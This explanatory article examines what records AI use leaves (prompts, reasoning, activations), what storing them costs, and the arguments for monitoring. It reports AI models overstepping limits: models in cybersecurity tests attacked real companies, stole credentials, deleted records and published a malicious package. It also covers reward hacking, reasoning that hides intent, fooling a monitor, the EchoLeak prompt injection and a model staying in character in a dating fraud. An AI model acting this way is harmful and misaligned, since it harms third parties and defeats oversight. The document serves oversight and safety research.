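# Recording the world's AI use: monitoring prompts, reasoning and activations, and who may see them

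## What an AI system leaves behind, and what recording all of it would mean

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by browsing, writing code and operating other software. Most people use them over the internet, on machines that someone else operates, and the operator can copy the request, the answer and much of the computation in between. Proposals to do this systematically range from one company keeping its customers' traffic for a month to a log of all AI use on Earth. Supporters hope to catch misuse and find out why accidents happened. Critics point out that people confide medical, legal and commercial secrets to these systems. The dispute became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, required 30-day retention for its strongest models and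 then offered storage under the customer's control.

### One question to a chatbot

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether she can take two medicines together, and attaches a photograph of the labels. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, already has information about her before any model runs. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the name, contact details, date of birth and payment information in her account, her internet address and browser, the time of the request, identifiers for her device, and a general location inferred from the internet address.

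The prompt is everything the model receives, and it is usually much longer than the question. It can include the photograph, the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Software cuts the text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and the model converts each token into a long list of numbers. Those lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms them using the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The weights are the same for every customer, and no request changes them. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute when they process this woman's prompt. The system uses the final layer's activations to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call running a finished model inference, as opposed to training.

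Many current models reason through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, writing what is called a chain of thought. Users seldom see it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, customers receive at most a summary written by a different model, and with the newest models they receive the summary only if they ask for it. The reply also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software sends back, still encrypted, with later messages. An employer that logs its staff's use of Claude through this interface can therefore hold a complete copy of the reasoning but cannot read it.

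### One task for an agent

Anthropic's documentation illustrates tool use with a question about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, then writes a request to call a weather function. The surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, runs the function and passes back "20°C, sunny". The model then writes an answer from that result. Even this small task takes two rounds of inference, and the second prompt contains the tool's result. A working agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the results may be emails, web pages or source code. Much of an agent's prompt is therefore material that its user never typed, and some of it belongs to other people.

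*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want from such a run: system and user prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions and outputs, logs from each scaffolding component, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers. Its test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described the flaw, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised the trick and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning.

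*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, adds permissions to the list. A log may show that an agent deleted a file without showing whether anyone had allowed it to. A complete record is also hard to keep because an agent's data can pass between companies. OpenAI warns developers that data an agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's retention rules, so no single firm necessarily holds the full record.

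### What each record gives away

| Record | About the user | About the model |
|---|---|---|
| Account data and metadata | Who asked, when, from roughly where and how often | Which version ran, for how long, over how many tokens |
| Prompt | The question, plus any files, health details or trade secrets sent with it | Which instructions and outside text could have influenced it |
| Chain of thought | Personal facts copied out of the prompt, and inferences drawn from them | Plans, errors, sometimes an explicit intention to cheat |
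| Tool calls and results | Searches, purchases, accounts and files | What it did, which may differ from what it reported |
| Output | What the user received | Whether it helped, refused or got something wrong |
| Activations | The prompt itself, for someone who also has the weights | Traces of processing that never became text |

A model's chain of thought can contain personal data that its answer leaves out. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles and asked whether a given detail, such as age, should be shared for a task such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values. Most models complied in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, which complied most often, did so in 5%. Personal details from the profiles appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning, depending on the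 model. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) later found protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Removing names only from archived prompts would therefore leave personal data in the archived reasoning.

The same text is useful to anyone worried about what the model might do. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that sufficiently long reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text, where people can usually follow it. Models caught exploiting flaws in a test have written phrases such as "Let's hack". But the text is incomplete,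 because a model can do short pieces of reasoning entirely in its activations. Some training methods could also teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning while the rest stays hidden.

This is why there is interest in recording activations as well. Activations can in principle identify the prompt that produced them, even though they look like anonymous rows of decimals. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Exceptions require special settings of the weights, which random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. The proof assumes arithmetic without rounding, so the rounding in real computers could in principle break the guarantee, but about five billion comparisons between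 prompts found no two with the same activations.

They then built a method for recovering a prompt from its activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so someone with the weights can try candidates for the first token until the computed activations match the recorded ones, keep that token, and move on to the second. A prompt of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* needs at most *T* × *V* trials. For ten tokens and the 128,255-token vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the maximum is nearly 1.3 million trials, but a guided search had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It recovered every token, in nine minutes on average. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on the older GPT-2 and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

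These results come from short prompts and small models, and the first method needs the activations at every position, so it is still unclear how much computation it would take to reconstruct a long document from a leading model's activations. The legal argument does not depend on how fast reconstruction is. Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and want the same data protection duties to apply to both. They note that Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerns what remains in a model after training, so it does not carry over to activations, which are computed from one person's request.

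It is harder to tell what activations reveal about the model. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, can look for one chosen pattern. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into English, then back into numbers as a check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports a score of about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models for the share of the original recovered this way. It cautions that the score only compares the two sets of numbers and does not test whether the English is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such descriptions sometimes make verifiably false claims about the prompt, and that further training does not reduce the rate.

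An operator can recover activations later without storing them. Because a model version's weights are fixed, anyone who has those weights, the full prompt and output, and the run's settings can run the request again (called replay) and recompute the activations, at least approximately. Some internal values are already kept after a request ends. OpenAI may keep encrypted key/value tensors, which a model derives from its activations, for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work on prompts that begin the same way.

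### Scanning, keeping, reading, proving

Arguments about "monitoring AI" often run together four acts that need different equipment and carry different risks.

Scanning means examining a request as it passes, usually with a classifier, a program that labels text or activity. It need not leave a copy. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing. The company keeps an image for manual review only when the classifier detects a likely case. Scanning requests one at a time can miss a harmful project that someone has split into ten innocent-looking questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for ZDR customers judged each interaction separately, while some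 serious risks may be visible only across several.

Retaining records supplies the missing history, but the records can then be stolen or demanded by courts. Reading them is a further step. OpenAI reserves the right to move some customers to an arrangement in which it stores their content in encrypted logs and lets programs check it, but bars human review unless the law requires it. Whether that counts as surveillance depends a good deal on how often the law requires human review.

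Proving is meant to assure an outsider, the verifier, that a model run by another party, the prover, received a particular prompt and produced a particular output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for part of this, calling for agents' actions to be "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", with logs that show tampering. A common tool is the commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record. The prover hands over the fingerprint at once and keeps the record private. If the verifier later asks to see the record, they can check it against the fingerprint, which will not match if the record was altered. A dishonest prover can still commit to an invented entry or leave one out. Replay can expose invented entries, but detecting omissions requires some independent measure of what the machines were doing, such as a network tap,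 which copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Proposals for checks between rival states build on these methods and try to avoid showing the verifier any prompts.

### From one company to every computer

At the smallest scope, a single company records its own service, but several firms may see the same request. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it and the application through which people reach it. For example, Microsoft hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral, and users of the language-learning app Duolingo Max reached OpenAI's GPT-4 through Duolingo. A logging rule that names only "the AI company" doesn't specify which of these firms must comply.

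A country can regulate every firm in its jurisdiction, and it may not need to collect their prompts. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin with totals, such as the volume of inference by industry and region. These would show when a critical sector depends heavily on AI, without exposing anyone's conversations. A treaty could extend common rules to the data centres that its members declare or discover, but it would not cover smaller machines or states that never joined.

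The last scope is every computer in the world, which most published proposals do not cover. The obstacle is open-weight models, which anyone can download. A cloud company that runs one still has records. But Stein and colleagues observe that when people run these models on their own hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect data from them at scale. Covering them would mean putting monitoring into private computers or controlling who may own capable ones, a much larger undertaking than regulating data centres.

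At any of these scopes, a recording scheme is defined by a few choices. The operator could keep the full text and reasoning, flagged passages, or only counts and fingerprints. Keeping records longer helps when an accident comes to light months after the request that caused it, but every extra month adds to what a thief could take. The choice of where to store records may cover only some of the data. OpenAI's regional storage option, for instance, covers customers' content but not account data or usage statistics. The provider or the customer could hold the keys to the record, or the keys could be divided so that neither can open it alone. The scheme must also set who may look and for what purpose. Those given access might include a safety team tracing one attack, a treaty inspector checking a declared workload, or a detective with a reverse warrant, which is a court order to identify users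 who typed certain words, without naming a suspect.

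## The arguments for recording every use of AI

The reasons people give for recording AI use justify schemes of very different sizes. A company investigating a fraud ring needs the recent traffic of many accounts. Someone who fears a coup wants the prompts of a few officials and executives and has little use for anyone else's. Only one well-known argument, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supports monitoring everyone.

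### Misuse spread over many accounts

AI companies usually begin their argument with the problem that users can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. The provider can recognise such a project only by comparing requests over time and between accounts, so it has to keep them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* concludes that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time".

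The clearest published case is a fraud described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed a serious illness, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model stayed in character.

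Stolen accounts pose a similar problem. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. A provider needs some record of what an account normally does to notice that a request to scan a website, which would be ordinary from a security firm, is odd from an accountant.

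The largest case is weaker evidence for recording every use than its size suggests. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in which operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, collected Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators moved to another. But every request included the same instruction telling Claude to write out its reasoning, and a live filter can look for that instruction. Anthropic also uses metadata to find networks of fake accounts, which doesn't require an archive of their prompts.

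OpenAI's cases mostly concern propaganda. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably run from China. One wrote comments as invented Americans, blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Many real Americans hold that view, so a single comment reveals little, but a batch of comments requested in Chinese for a set of invented personas is much more suspicious. The operators also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports describing their aims, so even in this case single documents revealed the operation. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced drew little or no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social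 media posts and led to a fake think tank, which also seems to have reached few people.

If the premise is right, it supports collecting data on accounts nobody suspects yet, because the provider doesn't know in advance which ones belong together. It doesn't support keeping the data for long, since the dating fraud would have been visible in a few weeks of traffic.

The argument also applies to less powerful models. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. One researcher working on bird flu used two of the weakest models, and Anthropic attributes this to the filters on the stronger ones. A retention rule for the strongest models alone, like the 30-day rule Anthropic introduced in 2026, would not have covered most of the misuse the company has documented.

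Whether the provider must hold a readable copy is also a separate question. OpenAI proposes to leave the content on the customer's systems or store it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software would do the comparing and send OpenAI the category and severity of a problem. In Anthropic's version, the alerts go to the customer. That should help a bank whose key has been stolen, but it would be useless if the customer were the dating studio.

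The same premise can also be used to argue for one archive covering the whole industry. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. The dating studio used other companies' models to edit photographs and suggest replies. But the companies handled that case by exchanging findings, without pooling their customers' prompts. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, similarly proposes that a central body collect reports of dangerous users and warn other developers, since banned users can move to another model. Such a body would need far less data than a central log would.

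### Agents that do damage unnoticed

An agent can cause damage that nobody asked for while pursuing an assigned task, and the victim may not notice. The agent's log may then be the only evidence, which is a reason to keep one for every run, including runs that seem to have gone well.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed activity logs, identifiers that show outsiders which agent they are dealing with, and monitoring that flags trouble as it happens. The logs matter because the same leak can have different causes that need different repairs, as Ezell and colleagues' later work on incident analysis shows with the example of EchoLeak.

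Events in July 2026 tested this argument. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own stored test runs for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the following day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them.

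In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the model could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with a matching web address, and attacked that instead. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. A later assessment by Anthropic adds that it deleted records.
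- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to go further.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

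Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything. The logs also preserved reasoning that nobody could have reconstructed from the damage. Mythos 5 wrote at first that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

The case for complete logs is strong when failures are rare. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept or read a random 1% of the runs, it would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Before July, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

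But these were the company's own tests, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off and no customer's secrets in the prompts, so logging everything did little harm to privacy. To justify logging every agent, including those that book restaurants, one would have to show that ordinary agents cause comparable harm. Anthropic thinks such break-ins are unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack something. Sealing the test environment would also have prevented the break-ins, which logging did not.

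### Reading old records again

Investigators often learn what to look for only after the event, and their tools improve. Records that seemed useless in January may help answer a question in August, if somebody has kept them. But this argument could justify keeping every record, since any of them might matter someday, so its strength depends largely on how often such records have proved useful.

The best evidence is a fourth incident that Anthropic's July search missed. The AI agent that the company used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed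 signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. If these records had been kept for only 30 days, the evidence of both would have been destroyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds a lesson for lawmakers, that duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and finding out can be very expensive.

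The second reading also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the stored transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having relied on the model's written statements about its beliefs. These experiments needed the full record of the run and the model itself, so counts or flagged passages would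 not have been enough.

Live scanning could also have caught these incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents, and the filters that ship with its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents from the July report. Stored records were needed because nobody was running live checks of that kind. Reviewing records afterwards can also fail. A newer monitor that reviews reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's own account that the targets were simulated.

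There is less evidence from customers' traffic. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had military uses. A search of past activity needs stored data, but Anthropic has not published how many of those projects a live filter would have caught, or how often its staff find misuse only by going back through old prompts.

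In several other cases, something else raised the alarm. In May 2026, a live filter blocked a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation that followed uncovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide their content. An outside research group told Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. After detecting an espionage campaign in 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent and banning accounts as it identified them. In these cases, records were probably more useful for finding out how far an operation reached than for discovering that it existed. That supports preserving an account's history once there is a reason to look at it, and retaining all users' records for a short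 time so that there is some history to preserve.

### One person who could kill millions

Bostrom's argument is older than ChatGPT. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from common materials at home. For dangers of this kind, the reasoning runs as follows:

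1. If invention continues, some technology may put mass destruction within the reach of individuals or small groups.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it whatever the penalty.
3. A single success would be catastrophic, so authorities would have to stop almost every attempt beforehand.
4. Preparations could take place in any home, so authorities could stop them reliably only if they could see what everyone was doing.

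A civilisation that draws such a ball therefore needs near-universal surveillance and the means to intervene quickly. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and pass suspicious scenes to human officers. He does not claim to have proved that the urn contains a black ball, and he treats surveillance as one option to weigh against its dangers.

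The argument is so demanding because stopping almost everyone who would use such a weapon is not enough. If one person in ten million would use it, a billion people with access would include about a hundred who would. A system that stopped 99% of them would still let one through.

The argument can take a milder form when applied to AI. If the hard part of making the weapon required help from a powerful model, authorities could monitor only the people who use such models. This works only if the use of that model is recorded, which is doubtful when people can run models on their own computers. The argument also supports live scanning more than an archive, since reading a log after an attack doesn't prevent it. Recent records would still be useful when preparations take weeks.

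Critics have attacked several parts of the argument. Caplan (2008), in *The Totalitarian Threat*, had already argued that a lasting worldwide dictatorship would itself be a catastrophe and that better technology could help one survive. On that view, surveillance could lead to an outcome as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, a danger that Bostrom acknowledges. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, challenge the assumption that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever societies decide. If governments can block the technology, they don't need to watch the whole population. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that collapse could also come from the growing complexity of the systems that people depend on. Watching individuals would do little to prevent such a collapse, because nobody would intend it.

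Published cases do not yet show AI giving one person this kind of power. The hacktivist with the stolen keys built a search engine holding tens of millions of rows of personal data, a grave invasion of privacy but not mass killing. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus that kills about half of the people with confirmed infections. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and the research was at a very early stage. It expects the effect to grow as models improve, so the threat deserves preparation. But present evidence is far from establishing the emergency that Bostrom's conclusion requires.

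De Mello Barreto starts from the threat of catastrophe from biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure but proposes a narrower system, modelled on the US law that makes banks keep certain records and report certain transactions. Software would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. A law could forbid companies to hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, require deletion after a set period, and bar the police from using the data against lesser crimes.

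### Records of the people in charge

In all of these arguments, the powerful watch everyone else, but another argument is for watching the powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the threat behind it in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought. Seizing a country has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do their work, a small group no longer needs them. Davidson et al. are especially concerned about AI built to obey one leader, loyalties that developers hide inside a model, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

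If fewer humans take part, there are fewer witnesses, and a log of what leaders ask AI to do could replace some of those witnesses. This argument applies to heads of government, military commands and the senior staff of AI companies. It doesn't justify recording the public, and a central archive of citizens' prompts would greatly help the kind of leader the report warns about.

Such a log works only if the person it describes cannot alter it or switch it off and someone independent can read it. AI companies have so far met these conditions only in part. Since July 2026 Anthropic has extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its own staff's use of frontier agents, but the company runs that monitoring. METR's agreement to investigate the break-ins does give outsiders broad access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks.

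Records of AI use have already exposed a modest case of political abuse. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score staff for dismissal, and to keep files on opposition figures. Claude refused when asked to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. A private company happened to hold these records and chose to publish the evidence.

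Laws that let citizens request government documents offer an older way to see how public officials use AI. In a forthcoming article that Reason excerpted in September 2026, the media lawyer Steve Zansberg argues that officials' prompts and the answers they receive should generally count as public records when they concern public business. Reporters in Washington State used such requests to obtain chats from two cities whose staff had used ChatGPT for mayoral letters, grant applications and policy documents. They revealed alleged bid-rigging and found that ChatGPT had written, word for word, half of a letter in which Bellingham's mayor asked the state for money to help a Native American tribe. The Texas transportation department also released its employees' conversations.

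Other bodies have refused to release prompts. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld the prompts behind its policies under an exemption that protects internal deliberation. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, and the city of Colorado Springs turned down similar requests. When Zansberg wrote, no court had published a decision on the question.

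A right to see records is of little use if nobody creates them. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records insulate their decisions from oversight. Zansberg likewise expects poor retention to be one of the main obstacles to access. An agency that buys a zero-retention service and keeps no copy of its own will have nothing to release, whatever a court decides. The agency can fix this by archiving its official AI use as it archives its letters. The AI company would not need to keep a copy, and nobody would need to record what private citizens type.

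## What it costs to store prompts, reasoning and activations

The text that people and programs exchange with AI systems is cheap to store, even for the whole world, but a full record of activations would need more disks than the world's factories make. This difference largely determines which recording schemes are practical.

### One token

A token of English averages about four characters, at one byte each, and ordinary compression can reduce those four bytes to around two. The chain of thought is also text, so a reasoning token costs no more to store than an answer token.

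The size of the activations depends on the model's dimensions, which most leading companies keep secret. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, is an exception. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168, meaning that each layer passes on a list of 7,168 numbers for every token. Computers commonly use two bytes for each of these numbers, which gives:

61 layers × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB per token

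Storing a trillion tokens as text would therefore take at most about 4 terabytes (TB), which fits on one hard disk. Storing their activations would take about 874,000 TB, more than 200,000 times as much.

This sum counts only the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, but a layer computes many others along the way. In all but one of its layers, Kimi K2 has 384 small sub-networks called experts, and it sends each token to eight of them plus one that every token uses. Each expert computes 2,048 inner values, so the nine together compute 18,432 per layer, over two and a half times the 7,168 counted in the sum. After the last layer, the model also scores each of the 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

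The largest omission is the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. For each new token, Kimi K2 computes 64 scores per layer for every earlier token. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, the scores for one new token would take up about 780 MB. There is little reason to store them, because anyone with the weights and the layer lists can recompute them.

Newer models tend to need more space. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that Kimi K2's successor has 93 layers of the same width as K2's, so storing its activations takes 1.33 MB per token at two bytes per number. Kimi K3 works with 8-bit activations, according to the chip maker NVIDIA (2026). An archive that kept one byte per number would need 0.67 MB per token.

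### A month of Google

Google publishes the largest token counts. Its products processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, about seven times as many as a year earlier, its chief executive said in *I/O 2026*, a speech at the company's developer conference (Pichai, 2026). About a quarter came through the interfaces that let other companies' software use Google's models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this part has since grown from 19 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

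At four bytes per token, a month of Google's text at the May rate takes 12,800 TB, and a year takes about 154,000 TB. Storage prices vary, but at $20 per terabyte for hard disks and $5 for tape, storing the year's text would take about $3.1 million of disks or $0.8 million of tape, counting only the bare hardware for a single copy. Copies, servers, electricity and staff might multiply the cost by ten, which would still be less than 0.02% of the $180 billion or more that Pichai expects Google to invest in 2026.

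If Google's models had Kimi K2's dimensions, their activations would fill 2.8 billion TB a month. Disks to hold a year's activations would cost about $670 billion, more than three times the company's investment budget. Tape would cost about $170 billion, nearly the whole budget. But Google could not buy that much storage at any price, because each month's activations would fill more than the world's storage makers ship in a year, which is roughly 2 billion TB.

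Google doesn't publish its models' dimensions, and small models probably handle much of this volume, such as summaries of search results. But even if the activations for each token took up a tenth of the space that Kimi K2's do, a year of them would need more storage than the world produces in a year.

Figures for other companies are less complete. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its developer platform, or about 0.26 quadrillion a month. A later compilation of statistics by Panto, a software company, puts the figure at 15 billion a minute, excluding ChatGPT conversations. A world total would have to include those conversations and traffic from Anthropic and the Chinese providers. If the monthly total were three times Google's May volume, a year of the world's AI text would fit on about $9 million of disks, so hardware costs are not a serious objection to a global archive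 of text.

The biggest token user inside OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is 400 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a laptop. Storing the activations of a model like Kimi K2 for the same tokens would require about $1.7 million of new disks every month.

### Long agent runs, pictures and video

Token counts overstate how much text there is to keep, because the same words can pass through a model many times. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cautions that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage. Computing effort is still roughly the right measure for activations.

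Agents are the main example of repeated input, because their software usually sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens. The model receives 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. That is about 20 million in all, but only 200,000 of them are new. An archive that saved every request whole would need 80 MB, while one that saved each token once would need 0.8 MB. Activations can also be saved once per token, because those at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. This would cut their storage from 17.6 TB to 175 GB, which is still a lot for one task. The saving shrinks when the agent's software summarises or rewrites the earlier history, since everything after the change is then new to the model.

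Images and sound take more space than text but are still affordable to store. Pichai reports that people have generated more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. At one megabyte each, they would take 50,000 TB, about as much as four months of the company's text. Google has also put its invisible watermark on 60,000 years of audio, which would take about 30,000 TB at the bit rate of an ordinary music file.

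A recording rule written for text would become far more expensive if it also covered everything a camera sees. One minute of compressed high-definition video takes about 37 MB, as much as nine million tokens of text. If a billion people each showed an AI system one minute of video a day, storing a year's recordings would require about $270 million of disks. At an hour a day each, which is plausible if people wear glasses with an AI assistant, a year's recordings would fill about 40% of the storage the world produces each year.

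An archive could save space by storing a link instead of a copy when a video is already online, but the owner may delete or replace the video. It could also compress pictures more heavily, but this changes the pixels, so the model would compute different activations if an investigator reran the request.

### Keeping part of the activations

The best public example of large-scale recording comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, while the model read 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. The activations took about 33 TB after compression, whereas the text itself would have taken about 12 GB.

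The difficult part was moving the activations off the GPUs, the chips that run the model, without leaving the GPUs idle. Goodfire's software first copies the activations to a reserved area of the GPU's memory. A separate program moves them to the computer's main memory, and another compresses them and writes them to disk. The software also has to sort the activations by request, because servers mix tokens from unrelated requests and cut long prompts into pieces. In a live service, a sorting error could store one customer's activations under another's name.

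One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines finished the job in about six hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. To record all 61 layers at 14,000 tokens a second, each machine would have to write about 12 gigabytes a second, far more than a single hard disk can handle.

The harvest was easier than recording a live service would be, because the model only had to process prepared texts. It can process many tokens of a prepared text at once, but it generates an answer one token at a time. Goodfire also does not report how fast the same machines run without recording, so its results do not show how much recording would slow a provider down.

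Ordinary compression probably won't solve the storage problem. At two bytes per number, one layer of 3 billion tokens takes up 43 TB before compression, so compression removed only about a quarter. Rounding each number to one byte would halve the size but lose detail. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Goodfire built from the activations it collected, can reduce the size further. It describes each list of numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If 50 patterns were active and each took four bytes to record, a layer would need 200 bytes per token instead of 14,336. But the archive would lose whatever the dictionary fails to capture, which might include the behaviour an investigator is looking for.

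Another partial record is the cache of key/value tensors that a model keeps to avoid repeating work. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3's cache at 22.9 gibibytes per million tokens, or about 25 KB per token, which is roughly a fiftieth of the space needed to store the activations from every layer. But the cache gives an investigator a much less complete view, because only 24 of the model's 93 layers add to it for each token. The others compress earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size.

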